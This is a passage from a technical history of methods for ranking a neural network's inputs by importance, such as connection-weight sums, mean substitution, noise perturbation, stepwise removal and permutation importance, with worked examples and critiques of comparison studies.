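which is 50.5% for $c=0.01$ and 99.5% for $c=100$. Nothing in the data can favour one value of $c$ over another, since the predictions are identical. The signed sum passes this test, giving 0 and 1 whatever the value of $c$.

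With nonlinear units, the signed sum is vulnerable too. Write $r(z)$ for the rectifier, and add to the network of the small example three hidden units and a constant that together contribute

$$10\,r(x_1)-10\,r(-x_1)-10\,r(x_1+100)+1000.$$

The first two terms add up to $10x_1$. As long as $x_1$ is above −100, the last two add up to $-10x_1$. Since $X_1$ has a standard deviation of 1, values below −100 practically never occur, so adding these terms doesn't change the predictions, the loss or the derivatives at real cases. But the products of the new weights are 10, 10 and −10, so the signed sum for $X_1$ rises from 2 to 12 while that for $X_2$ stays at 2.

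A defender of these methods could reply that nobody trained these networks, and that training might not produce such unnecessary weights. This is plausible when analysts train with weight decay, as many do. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, which would push $c$ towards zero and shrink the three superfluous units. Without the penalty, shrinking them would not lower the loss.

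The problem can also occur in trained networks. Kingston and colleagues compared their final network for the time series with the one from the first round, which still had 15 inputs. The two had almost equal errors, 0.544 and 0.542, and their plotted outputs nearly coincided. In the larger network, however, the largest signed sums, about 3.5 each, were for $x_{t-12}$ and $x_{t-13}$, neither of which is in the equation. The sums for the true inputs were 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99.

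Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that the weights had revealed this when the error had not. But the sums can hardly describe how that network behaved on the data. Neighbouring values of this series are positively correlated, so slopes of 3.5 on both inputs would make the output vary more than five times as widely as the series, and the predictions would have been terrible. More likely, the large weights led into a hidden unit that was saturated for most cases, so they had little effect. The weights did show that something was odd about the larger network, but they were a poor guide to which inputs drove its predictions.

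The objection still comes up in practice. On a SAS forum, a user called rboire proposed adding up the absolute weights from each input to the first hidden layer and ignoring all later weights. Wendy Czika and Brett Wujek, both SAS employees, advised against it. Czika repeated the point that very different weights can give the same model and linked to a page by Sarle. Wujek suggested training a decision tree to imitate the network's outputs and measuring importance in the tree.

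### Deep networks, and why the methods survived

The signed sum has a natural extension to several hidden layers: multiply the weights along every path from the input to the output and add up the products. In matrix form, with $W_1,\dots,W_L$ as the weights into successive hidden layers and $v$ as the output weights, the scores are the entries of

$$v^{\mathsf T}W_L\cdots W_2W_1.$$

R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* lists this as an advantage over Garson's algorithm, which was designed for one hidden layer. The calculation is easy, but it leaves out the slope of the activation function at every layer. A path through three layers of rectifiers affects the output only when all three of its units are active, but the sum counts it in full for every case. Correcting this means applying the chain rule through all the layers, which gives the derivative again, which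 can only be computed with data.

These methods are harder to apply to newer network designs. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. According to R Documentation's *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, the software discards the weights of these connections before computing Garson's scores, which can make the results misleading. For the signed sum, the software adds them to the total, a step that was not part of the original method. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the strength of many connections is calculated from the input, so those connections have no fixed weight to multiply.

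The methods remained attractive for small networks because they are easy to use. Someone who has only the weights can compute either score in a single pass, which is useful when the training data are confidential or lost. Free software also helped. Beck's *NeuralNetTools* describes a package for the statistical language R that computes importance from the weights of networks built with four common R packages. RDocumentation's *NeuralNetTools* (2022) lists 4,867 downloads a month for version 1.5.3, which includes Garson's algorithm. *Detecting SNP markers discriminating horse breeds by deep learning* used both measures on a network with 40 hidden units to choose genetic markers that distinguish horse breeds.

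## 1991 to 1999: the accuracy lost when an input is disturbed or removed

Derivatives and connection weights describe how a network turns inputs into an output, but they don't involve the true outcomes. In the 1990s, some researchers instead measured an input's importance by how much the network's error grew when that input was disturbed or removed.

Spoiling an input takes little computation. An article from the Society of Actuaries (2018) explains that the network keeps its input unit for the spoiled variable, so there is no need to train a new network for each variable. The measure is also model-agnostic, because it needs only the model's outputs and the true outcomes.

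Saturation also distorts the rise in loss less than it distorts measures based on derivatives. If the true class changes from 0 to 1 at $x=0.5$, the steep classifier from the discussion of derivatives has a squared loss of about 0.02. Setting every $x$ to 0.5 makes the output always 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.23, to 0.25. Making the border ten times as sharp increases the average squared derivative tenfold, but the rise in loss only goes from 0.23 to 0.25.

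### Replacing an input by its average

Utans and Moody (1991), in *Selecting neural network architectures via the prediction risk*, wanted to choose a network's design by its prediction risk, the expected error on new cases. They applied this to corporate bonds. Standard & Poor's grades the risk that a firm will fail to repay its debts, but outsiders don't know exactly how it decides the grade. In *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, Moody and Utans predicted these grades for 196 firms from ten financial ratios. With so few firms, each unnecessary input gives the network extra weights that can fit noise, so they needed to know which inputs to try removing first.

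They defined the sensitivity of the network to input $j$ as the rise in average squared error when the average $\bar x_j$ replaces that input in every case:

$$S_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big[\big(y_n-f(x^{(n)}\text{ with }x_j=\bar x_j)\big)^2-\big(y_n-f(x^{(n)})\big)^2\Big].$$

In the small example, setting $X_1$ to its mean of 0 reduces the output to $x_2$. The error is then $X_1$ plus the noise, so the loss rises from 1 to 2, and $S_1=1$. $X_2$ gets the same score. For the second network, $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, the loss starts at 1.05 and rises to 1.35 without $X_1$ and to 3.15 without $X_2$. The scores are 0.30 and 2.10, close to this network's squared derivatives.

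Moody and Utans deleted inputs in order of increasing sensitivity and compared the resulting networks by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The best network kept eight of the ten ratios. By another method, they also removed nine individual weights, five of which belonged to the two deleted inputs. Together, the two kinds of pruning lowered the cross-validated error from 1.81 to 1.70 steps on the rating scale.

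A larger test used the US Index of Industrial Production, a monthly measure of economic activity. Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) predicted its rate of change 12 months ahead from 48 candidate inputs, derived from about ten economic series. Pruning by sensitivity removed 35 inputs and cut the number of weights from 151 to 46, and the smaller network predicted better on held-out months. However, these months were a random sample from the same 40 years as the training months. Predicting a month whose neighbours are in the training data is easier than forecasting the future, so the test is weak evidence of how well the selected inputs would have worked in real forecasting.

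The sensitivities came from the training data, which can make a useless input look important. Suppose overfitting has added $0.3u$ to the network's output in the small example, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to the outcome. On new cases the loss is 1.09, and replacing $u$ by its mean lowers it to 1, so the sensitivity is negative. On the training cases, the same replacement would probably raise the loss, because the network learned the term from those cases.

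### Inputs that share information

Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, acknowledged that the method neglects correlations between inputs. This can lead it to remove the wrong one. Add to the small example a third input $X_3$, also with variance 1 but independent of the other two:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+0.7X_3+\text{noise}.$$

For a network that has learned this exactly, the sensitivities are 1, 1 and 0.49, so $X_3$ is the first candidate for removal. But once the network is retrained, removing $X_3$ raises the error by 0.49, while removing $X_1$ raises it by only 0.19, because $X_2$ provides most of the same information. Cross-validation would show that removing $X_3$ was harmful, but a search that follows the order of the sensitivities would not then try removing $X_1$ alone.

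As an improvement, Moody suggested transforming the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and pruning those instead. In the original two-variable example, the combinations are proportional to $X_1+X_2$ and $X_1-X_2$. The network uses only the sum, so the difference has a sensitivity of zero and can be removed without losing accuracy. This makes the network smaller, but computing the sum still requires both measurements, so it would not let a hospital stop paying for a laboratory test. The scores also no longer refer to the original variables.

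Moody also offered a shortcut for networks with very many inputs. It multiplies the derivative of each case's squared error with respect to the input by the input's average minus its value. In the small example, the derivative for $X_1$ is $-2$ times the noise, and multiplying it by $0-x_1$ gives $2x_1$ times the noise. This averages to zero because the noise is independent of $X_1$, although the true sensitivity is 1. The same happens to every input of a network that has learned the true average of $Y$ exactly, so the shortcut fails for the best networks. The rise in error comes from the squared term of the expansion, which the shortcut drops.

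### Why the replacement value matters

Andersson (2000), in *Algorithmic approaches for studies of variable influence, contribution and selection*, described a method similar to mean substitution called sequential zeroing of weights. It sets all the weights from one input to the first hidden layer of the trained network to zero, measures the effect, and moves on to the next input. On artificial data, the results closely resembled the functions that had generated the data.

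Setting an input's weights to zero has the same effect as setting its value to zero. Many analysts shift every input to have a mean of zero before training, and zeroing the weights is then the same as substituting the mean. This may explain why Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, got exactly the same contributions from both methods on data about trout spawning sites.

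Without such a shift, substituting an input's mean and zeroing its weights can give very different results. Moody warned against setting inputs to zero arbitrarily, because training has adjusted the constants in the hidden units to the inputs' usual level. Suppose someone adds 10 to every value of $X_1$ and the network's constants subtract it again, so the predictions stay the same. Substituting the mean still raises the loss from 1 to 2, but zeroing the weights raises it to 102.

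In the small example, replacing $X_1$ by a constant $c$ gives a loss of $2+c^2$, which is smallest when $c$ is the mean, 0, and rises to 6 when $c$ is two standard deviations from it. For other variables, the mean may be a strange choice. If 40% of loan applicants own their homes, the mean of the yes-or-no variable is 0.4, a value that no applicant has and that never occurs in the training data.

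A comparison of 16 ways to rank inputs suggests that such details can matter in practice. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000) ranked mean substitution first and a method by Lee and colleagues last, though both set each input to a fixed value and measure the loss of performance. To judge a method, they removed inputs in the order it gave, trained at least ten networks on each remaining subset, and looked for the subset with the best test accuracy. On diabetes data, mean substitution led to a subset of three inputs with 77.3% accuracy, and Lee's method led to a subset of seven with 69.7%, but on heart disease data the two methods' accuracies were indistinguishable. The experiment measures how useful each ranking is for discarding inputs, so it can't show which method best describes what a given network relies on.

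### Adding noise

Another method, which became known as the Perturb method, disturbs the values of one input and leaves the other inputs unchanged. De Oña and Garrido trace it to Yao and colleagues in 1998 and to Scardi and Harding in 1999 in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (2014).

Both groups worked on forecasting problems with many candidate causes. Yao also co-wrote *Neural networks for the analysis and forecasting of advertising and promotion impact* (Poh, Yao and Jašic, 1998), which used networks to study how advertising and promotion affect sales. In *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*, Scardi and Harding estimated how much organic matter microscopic algae produce in Chesapeake Bay. They trained one network with three inputs and another with 12. Both networks did better than conventional models, but only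 the larger one was truly accurate. The paper also included a sensitivity analysis. Ecologists had only recently started using networks for such problems. Two years earlier, *Artificial neural network approach for modelling and prediction of algal blooms*, by Recknagel, French and colleagues, had predicted the timing and size of blooms of ten dominant algae in four bodies of fresh water, using up to 12 years of environmental measurements.

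De Oña and Garrido used fixed noise levels, increasing an input by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of its original value, and calculated the mean squared difference between the outputs before and after each increase. They defined an input's importance as the gap between the highest and lowest of these figures, so the 50% level largely determined the ranking.

Changing an input by a percentage of its original value is awkward because the size of the change depends on where the scale has its zero. A 10% increase adds 2 degrees to a temperature of 20 °C, but 29 degrees if the same temperature is recorded as 293 kelvin. A value of zero never changes. De Oña and Garrido applied the method to passengers' ratings of a bus service from 0 to 10, where a 50% increase turns a 9 into an impossible 13.5. Other versions avoid the dependence on the scale's zero by adding random noise of a chosen size.

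Adding random noise of standard deviation $s$ to $X_1$ raises the loss in the small example to $1+s^2$, which is 1.01 for $s=0.1$, 1.25 for $s=0.5$ and 101 for $s=10$. The analyst can therefore make the score as large as they like by adding more noise, and there is no obvious noise level to choose.

Small noise leaves most of the variable's information in place. At $s=0.1$, the disturbed $X_1$ still has a correlation of 0.995 with the original, and even at $s=0.5$ the correlation is 0.89. The rise in loss then describes the network's response to slight errors of measurement, and says little about how it would do without the variable. For a smooth network that has learned the true average of $Y$, the rise under small noise is approximately

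$$s^2\times\text{the average of }\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2,$$

which is the PaD measure again, multiplied by a constant. It therefore has the same trouble with flat regions.

For this reason, the ranking can change with the noise level. Let $X_1$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X_2$ be either $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. Suppose that the outcome is

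$$Y=0.5X_1+g(X_2)+\text{noise},$$

where $g$ is $-1$ for negative values and 1 for positive ones, and that the network has learned this function. Noise in $X_1$ always costs something. Noise in $X_2$ costs nothing until it is large enough to push a value across zero, but then it changes the output by 2.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Rise in loss from disturbing $X_1$ | Rise in loss from disturbing $X_2$ |
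|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.091 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.635 |

$X_1$ ranks first at 40% of a standard deviation, and $X_2$ ranks first at 50%. The variables, the network and the data are the same in every row.

De Oña and Garrido's version also departs from the question of whether the error grows, because it compares outputs with outputs and leaves out the true outcomes. If $x'$ is the disturbed case, then on average

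$$(Y-f(x'))^2-(Y-f(x))^2=(f(x)-f(x'))^2+2\,(Y-f(x))(f(x)-f(x')).$$

The left side is the rise in loss, and the first term on the right is the movement of the output. The last term averages to zero if the network has learned the true average of $Y$ and the disturbance does not depend on the outcome, so the two versions then agree. They can disagree when the network is wrong. For the network that had learned the useless term $0.3u$, replacing $u$ by its mean moves the output by 0.09 in mean square, which makes $u$ look important, but the loss on new cases falls by 0.09.

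### Removing an input and training again

Stepwise methods, which statisticians had long used for regression, leave the variable out, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a replacement value. In the backward version, the analyst trains the network without each input in turn, deletes the input whose absence raises the error least, and repeats with the rest. In the forward version, the analyst starts with no inputs and keeps adding the one that lowers the error most.

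Forward and backward searches can give the same variable very different scores. In the small example, a model with no inputs has a loss of 4.8. The best model with $X_1$ alone predicts $1.9x_1$ and has a loss of 1.19, and the best model with $X_2$ alone has the same loss. A forward search gives whichever variable it adds first a score of 3.61 and the other a score of 0.19, although the two play identical roles. On real data, chance differences in the sample would decide which is added first. A backward search starts with both variables. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.19, but the importance of the remaining variable then rises to 3.61.

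Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Going from 48 inputs to 13 by backward elimination, as in the study of industrial production, would take 1,085 training runs even without cross-validation. This explains the appeal of the faster variants that Gevrey and colleagues call "improved stepwise", which keep the trained network and either delete the input's weights or hold the input at its mean. These are the same methods as Andersson's zeroing and Moody's substitution. But they measure something different from removal with retraining. In the small example, removal with retraining gives $X_1$ an importance of 0.19 and substitution gives it 1, so an analyst who uses substitution to approximate retraining will overestimate the accuracy lost without $X_1$ by a factor of five.

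Chance also affects the comparison between two trained networks. Training from different random weights can produce different losses, so a rise in error may come partly from an unlucky start. Moody addressed this by starting each retraining from the network's existing weights, expecting a small change to the network to require only a small adjustment. This reduces the effect of chance, but it may also keep the new network close to a solution that made sense only with the deleted input. Averaging over many random starts is safer but takes many times as much computation.

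De Oña and Garrido recount that in 1998 Sung compared three ways of ranking inputs on data from petroleum engineering: derivatives, the change in mean squared error, and fuzzy curves. He found that fuzzy curves performed best. A fuzzy curve plots a weighted average of the outcome against one input, giving most weight to cases with similar values of that input. The more the curve rises and falls, the higher the input ranks. This method needs no network and measures how the outcome varies with each input alone. In the small example, the curve for $X_1$ would have a slope of about 1.9, because it also reflects the effect of $X_2$. In the earlier example of the two coin flips, both curves are flat, so neither flip seems to matter. Sung's result may show that simple associations were a good guide to those data, but it does not show that fuzzy curves are a better measure of what a network uses.

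### What permutation later settled

Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among the cases, removed the need to choose a constant or a noise level. Every replacement is a value that the variable really takes, and shuffling removes the variable's connection with the outcome, whereas noise only weakens it. Pizarroso (2025) counts permutation among the most commonly used importance measures for neural networks. Like substituting a constant or adding noise, however, it keeps the trained network fixed, so it can't replace retraining. It can also create the same unrealistic combinations of inputs as Lek's profile method.

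## 2003 to 2014: comparisons of the methods, and rankings that changed with retraining

By the early 2000s, ecologists could rank a network's inputs by computing derivatives, examining connection weights, or disturbing or removing inputs. These methods often gave different rankings, so several groups compared them to find the best one.

### Seven methods on one set of field data

In 2003, Gevrey and colleagues applied seven methods to a network that predicted the density of brown trout redds, which are nests dug in gravel, from habitat characteristics. They preferred PaD, the sum of squared derivatives, because it gave the most complete results. Lek's profile method came second because it shows how the output changes over an input's range. The Perturb method and a simplified method based on connection weights classified the inputs well but lacked stability. The two "improved stepwise" methods,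 which keep the trained network, did not show the inputs' contributions clearly enough. Classical stepwise selection gave the poorest results.

Nobody knows how much each habitat variable really matters to trout, so the comparison could not test the methods' accuracy. It could only judge whether their answers were detailed, stable and easy to read, and a wrong answer can be all three. It also put classical stepwise selection at a disadvantage. That method retrains the network, so its results should differ from those of the others when habitat variables are correlated, even if it works perfectly.

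### Simulated data with a known answer

Olden and colleagues made the same objection to field data in 2004, so they ran the methods on simulated data for which they had set the relationships between the inputs and the outcome. They added the connection weight method, which sums the products of weights and keeps their signs. They then measured how similar each method's ranking was to the true one.

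The connection weight method had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only one that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others found only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst. PaD, which had done best a year earlier, scored no higher than 0.74.

Two later simulations gave different results. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed holdback input randomisation (HIPR). Much like permutation importance, it randomises one input of a trained network at a time and measures how much predictive ability the network loses. They simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships (collinear inputs are strongly correlated) and repeated the procedure on networks trained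 on each data set. HIPR recovered the correct order of importance every time and matched or outperformed the connection weight method. It makes no assumptions about the network's architecture.

The other simulation gave the opposite result for Garson's algorithm. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws, and ran a new simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's algorithm was preferable to the connection weight method on every simulated sample.

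This reversal seems to have had little influence. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) notes that Olden's method has outperformed Garson's in various simulations, and doesn't mention any in which Garson's did better. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex*, a neuroscience study, repeats the 2004 conclusion that connection weights are the best method. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* acknowledges that no method is a gold standard, but adopts connection weights as a reliable one. *NeuralSens* (2020), which presents software for sensitivity analysis, shares Gevrey and colleagues' preference for partial derivatives. It favours them over Garson's, Olden's and Lek's methods, although they take longer to compute, especially for large networks and large data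 sets.

### Why the winner depends on the simulation

Simulating data fixes the process, but the simulator still chooses which process to simulate, and this choice can decide the contest. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $r(z)$ be the rectifier. Suppose that a network has learned

$$f(x)=r(x_1)-r(-x_1)+0.5\,r(x_2)-0.5\,r(-x_2),$$

which equals $x_1+0.5x_2$. The signed sums are 2 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$, so the connection weight method ranks them correctly. Now change the minus sign before $r(-x_1)$ to a plus. The function becomes $|x_1|+0.5x_2$, and the signed sum for $X_1$ falls to 0, because its two paths cancel. Yet $X_1$ is still the more useful input, since losing it would cost 0.36 in squared loss and losing $X_2$ would cost 0.25.

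Mak and Blanning's version of Garson's algorithm gives $X_1$ 67% in both cases because it ignores signs. (The other version gives a tie.) A comparison on the second process would therefore favour Garson's algorithm, while one on linear data, with a network whose paths partly offset each other, would favour the signed sum. The signed sum generally suits nearly linear relationships, because each input then moves the output in one direction and the sum follows the slope. Its score of 0.92 shows that it worked on the relationships that Olden and colleagues simulated, but the result can't be carried over to data with peaks and thresholds, which are common in ecology.

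The "true ranking" also depends on the definition of importance. When inputs are correlated, disturbing them and removing them with retraining can give different rankings, both of them correct. A comparison that scores both kinds of method against a single true ranking therefore assumes one definition. This matters particularly for Kemp and colleagues' collinear data, where methods are judged by their definition of importance.

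Another reason to read the early verdicts cautiously is that researchers were testing methods they had helped to develop. Dimopoulos and Lek had helped to develop the two methods that came first and second in the 2003 comparison, Olden had co-proposed the winner of 2004, and Kemp and colleagues had invented HIPR. Even when they test fairly, people who develop a method tend to have a particular kind of relationship in mind and are likely to simulate that kind.

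### Is it the measure or the network?

Papadokonstantakis, Lygeros and Jacobsson (2006), in *Comparison of recent methods for inference of variable influence in neural networks*, asked a more modest question: how far do methods from different traditions agree? They used artificial and real data sets that varied in size, complexity and noise, and networks of different sizes. Their four methods were:

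- an information-theoretic method, which selects inputs by how much information they carry about the outcome
- automatic relevance determination (ARD), which is Bayesian
- the general influence measure, which analyses the network's weights
- sequential zeroing of weights, which switches off one input at a time

ARD works during training. Ordinary weight decay penalises all weights equally, but ARD gives each input its own penalty:

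$$\text{loss}+\sum_j\alpha_j\sum_k w_{kj}^2.$$

The algorithm estimates the strengths $\alpha_j$ from the data by alternating between two steps. It trains the weights with the current penalties, then raises $\alpha_j$ for inputs whose weights have stayed small and lowers it for inputs whose weights have grown. As the weights of a useless input shrink, its penalty rises and shrinks them further. When the algorithm finishes, a low $\alpha_j$ indicates that input $j$ is relevant.

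Garson's algorithm can give a high score to an input whose large weights cancel out. ARD would avoid this by shrinking those weights towards zero. But ARD still judges an input by the size of its weights into the hidden layer, and an input with a small, sharply curved effect needs large weights there. ARD can therefore rank such an input above one with a strong linear effect.

The general influence measure and zeroing weights gave similar results, and both differed from ARD, even on larger data sets. The information-theoretic method mostly agreed with the first two but was more affected by the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in the data needed as inputs are added.

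Papadokonstantakis and colleagues point out that ARD disagreed with the other methods even though the networks were about equally accurate. ARD changes the training, so it produces a different network from the one an analyst would otherwise get. The disagreement may therefore come from the measures themselves or from the networks relying on different inputs.

Applying several measures to the same network isolates the effect of the choice of measure. Ibrahim compared seven measures this way in 2013. In *Day32*, csiu (2017) recalculated four of them from the published weights of a network with three inputs and four hidden units. All four ranked the inputs in the same order, but the shares of importance they assigned to each input differed widely.

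| Measure | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most squares | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Modified connection weights | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| Connection weights | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Garson's algorithm | 57% | 25% | 18% |

"Most squares" adds up the squared changes in an input's weights between the start and end of training. It leaves out the weights to the output, and csiu objected that its result depends on the random starting weights. The modified version of connection weights multiplies each sum by a partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are associated after accounting for others.

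Connection weights and Garson's algorithm differ here because Garson's algorithm, in the version that csiu used, counts every hidden unit equally. Signs can't explain the gap, since all twelve products of weights in this network are positive. Mak and Blanning's version of the algorithm gives input 2 a share of 65%, much closer to the 69% from connection weights. A figure such as "57% of the importance" therefore depends as much on the convention used as on the network.

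### One method, fifty networks

Different starting weights can change the ranking of the inputs as well as their shares of the total importance. Kingston and colleagues note that no training algorithm is guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. When inputs are correlated, the result depends on the starting weights even if only one set of weights has the lowest loss.

In the small example, suppose an analyst fits $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by gradient descent with tiny steps. The best weights are 1 and 1. Because the inputs are nearly interchangeable, an error in the sum $w_1+w_2$ raises the loss much more than an equal error in the difference $w_1-w_2$, so training corrects the sum 19 times as fast. By the time it has removed 99% of the initial error in the sum, 78% of the initial error in the difference remains.

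If training starts at $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=-0.5$ and stops at that time, the weights are 1.38 and 0.60. If it starts at $-0.5$ and 0.5, the weights are 0.60 and 1.38. Both models have a loss of 1.03, barely above the minimum of 1, but PaD gives $X_1$ 84% of the importance in the first model and 16% in the second.

De Oña and Garrido measured this kind of instability in 2014. Their data came from a 2007 survey of 858 bus passengers in and around Granada, who rated 12 aspects of the service and its overall quality. They trained 1,500 networks to predict the overall rating, 50 for each size from 1 to 30 hidden units. They then applied four methods to all 50 networks with six hidden units, because that size had the lowest average error on test data. These 50 networks differed only in their random starting weights.

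The scores, expressed as percentages of the highest score, varied widely from one network to the next. With the profile method, bus frequency always scored above 70% and cleanliness below 50%. With the Perturb method, bus frequency always scored above 55% and cleanliness below 20%. With connection weights, and especially with partial derivatives, any variable could score anything from 0% to 100%. De Oña and Garrido concluded that the ranking from a single network was too unpredictable with all four methods.

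They recommended the partial derivatives method least because its scores varied most. Gevrey and colleagues had ranked that method first and criticised the Perturb method as unstable, so the two studies' findings differ on stability as well as ranking.

The remedy was to average each variable's importance over the 50 networks. Cao and Qiao had suggested in 2008 studying a group of well-performing networks instead of one. The averages for eight of the 12 variables are listed below, with ranks among all 12 in parentheses.

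| Variable | Profile | Perturb | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |
| Speed | 78% (2) | 64% (2) | 76% (2) | 73% (2) |
| Information | 64% (3) | 43% (3) | 67% (3) | 71% (3) |
| Proximity | 60% (4) | 23% (7) | 55% (4) | 58% (6) |
| Punctuality | 54% (5) | 33% (4–5) | 51% (6) | 64% (4) |
| Safety | 53% (6) | 33% (4–5) | 51% (5) | 48% (8) |
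| Accessibility | 17% (11) | 8% (11) | 15% (12) | 37% (12) |
| Cleanliness | 3% (12) | 7% (12) | 27% (11) | 44% (10) |

All four methods now agreed on the top three variables, and the rank correlation between any two methods over all 12 variables was between 0.90 and 0.98. As further support, de Oña and Garrido cited studies that used other techniques and also found frequency, speed, punctuality and proximity most important. Their results match those studies less closely than they suggest, because the Perturb method ranked proximity only seventh.

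They considered the remaining differences between the methods' percentages the main weakness of their approach, and advised asking an expert which method's values were closest to what one would expect. This advice is risky, because an expert who chooses the method that confirms their expectations learns little from the network. Some of the difference between the percentages also arises only because the Perturb method scores squared changes in the output, while the profile method scores unsquared ones. Squaring the profile percentages gives 60% for speed and 41% for information, close to the Perturb method's 64% and 43%.

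### What averaging cures and what it hides

Averaging reduces the part of a score that comes from the random start. If the scores of single networks have a standard deviation of $s$, the average over 50 independently started networks has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{50}$, about a seventh of $s$. In the small example, the weights 1.38 and 0.60 average to 0.99 for both inputs, which is almost exactly right.

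Averaging over networks does not correct an error that all the networks share. If 50 networks have all learned $|x_1|$ with two opposite paths, the signed sum for $X_1$ is zero in each network, so the average is also zero. Averaging also does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of passengers. All the networks learned from the same survey, and a survey of another 858 passengers might have produced a different ranking, no matter how many networks an analyst trained.

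Agreement between the averages is also weaker evidence than it looks. If passengers' overall ratings rise roughly linearly with their ratings of each aspect, all four methods mostly reflect the same slopes, so they should agree once averaging removes the noise. They might disagree on data with peaks or strong interactions.

An average can also hide disagreement between networks. For the profile method, de Oña and Garrido averaged the 50 curves and then measured the height of the average curve. The average curve for cleanliness was almost flat, so cleanliness scored 3%. This could happen if cleanliness had little effect in any network, or if it raised satisfaction in half the networks and lowered it in the other half. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the separate curves.

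The average importance of an input across many networks can differ from its importance to their averaged output. Suppose, in the small example, that half the networks have learned $2x_1$ and the other half $2x_2$, each with a loss of 1.2. Replacing $X_1$ by its mean raises the loss of the first kind by 3.6 and leaves that of the second unchanged, so the average importance of $X_1$ is 1.8, although no single network has that value. Averaging the networks' outputs instead gives $x_1+x_2$, which has a loss of 1 and an importance of 1 for $X_1$.

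Which of these numbers is useful depends on the purpose. An average makes sense for a bus company that wants to know what its passengers value, because the company isn't interested in any particular network. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's own network relied on, so an average over 49 networks the lender never used doesn't help.

Reporting the spread across training runs as well as the average preserves more information. De Oña and Garrido describe a 2011 method by Paliwal and Kumar that trains the network many times and computes importance from the first and third quartiles of the weights. Deep networks still need repeated training, as *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* found by retraining one of them 50 times.

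Some of this spread may come from networks that had trained badly, because De Oña and Garrido included all 50 networks of the chosen size, whatever their individual errors. On the other hand, 50 random starts reach only the networks that ordinary training tends to find. Other networks may predict just as well but rely on the inputs in ways that none of the 50 does.

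## From 2001: permutation importance for any model, and the problem of correlated inputs

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests, together with a new way to rank their inputs. Each tree in a forest learns from a random sample of the cases, so some cases, known as the tree's out-of-bag cases, play no part in its training. Breiman ran these cases through the tree twice, the second time after shuffling the values of one input among them, and recorded how much accuracy the tree lost. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, write the score of input $j$ in tree $t$ as

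$$\mathrm{VI}_t(j)=\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\Big(\mathbf 1[y_i=f_t(x_i)]-\mathbf 1[y_i=f_t(x_i^{\pi})]\Big).$$

Here $B_t$ is the set of out-of-bag cases, $x_i^{\pi}$ is case $i$ after the shuffle, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The forest's score is the average over its trees.

Unlike added noise, shuffling breaks the input's link with the outcome completely and leaves its mean and spread unchanged. Keeping the spread affects the score when a network has learned a false relationship. For the network that had picked up the useless term $0.3u$, replacing $u$ by its mean gave a negative score. Shuffling $u$ gives a score of zero, because the term adds as much error after shuffling as before and the loss on new cases stays at 1.09.

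### The switched loss

Nothing in this procedure requires trees. Fisher and colleagues shuffle the inputs to the whole model instead of those to each tree, so their version works for any model $f$. They define it through two cases, $a$ and $b$, drawn independently from the population. Case $b$ keeps its outcome and its other inputs, written $X_2$, but gets its value of $X_1$ from case $a$. The switched loss is the expected loss on such mixed cases, and the original loss is the ordinary expected loss:

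$$e_{\text{switch}}(f)=\mathbb E\,L\big(f,(Y^{b},X_1^{a},X_2^{b})\big),\qquad e_{\text{orig}}(f)=\mathbb E\,L\big(f,(Y,X_1,X_2)\big).$$

Model reliance is their ratio:

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

In the small example, the network computes $x_1+x_2$. After the switch, its error is $X_1^b-X_1^a$ plus the noise. These three terms are independent and each has variance 1, so the loss rises from 1 to 3 and $MR=3$. Replacing $X_1$ by its mean raised the loss only to 2, because a constant adds no variance.

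For a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with squared loss, Fisher and colleagues derive a general formula:

$$MR=1+\frac{2}{e_{\text{orig}}}\Big(\beta_1\operatorname{Cov}(Y,X_1)-\beta_1\beta_2\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\Big).$$

The first network gives $1+2(1.9-0.9)=3$ again. For the second network, $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$, the reliance is 1.52 on $X_1$ and 5.14 on $X_2$.

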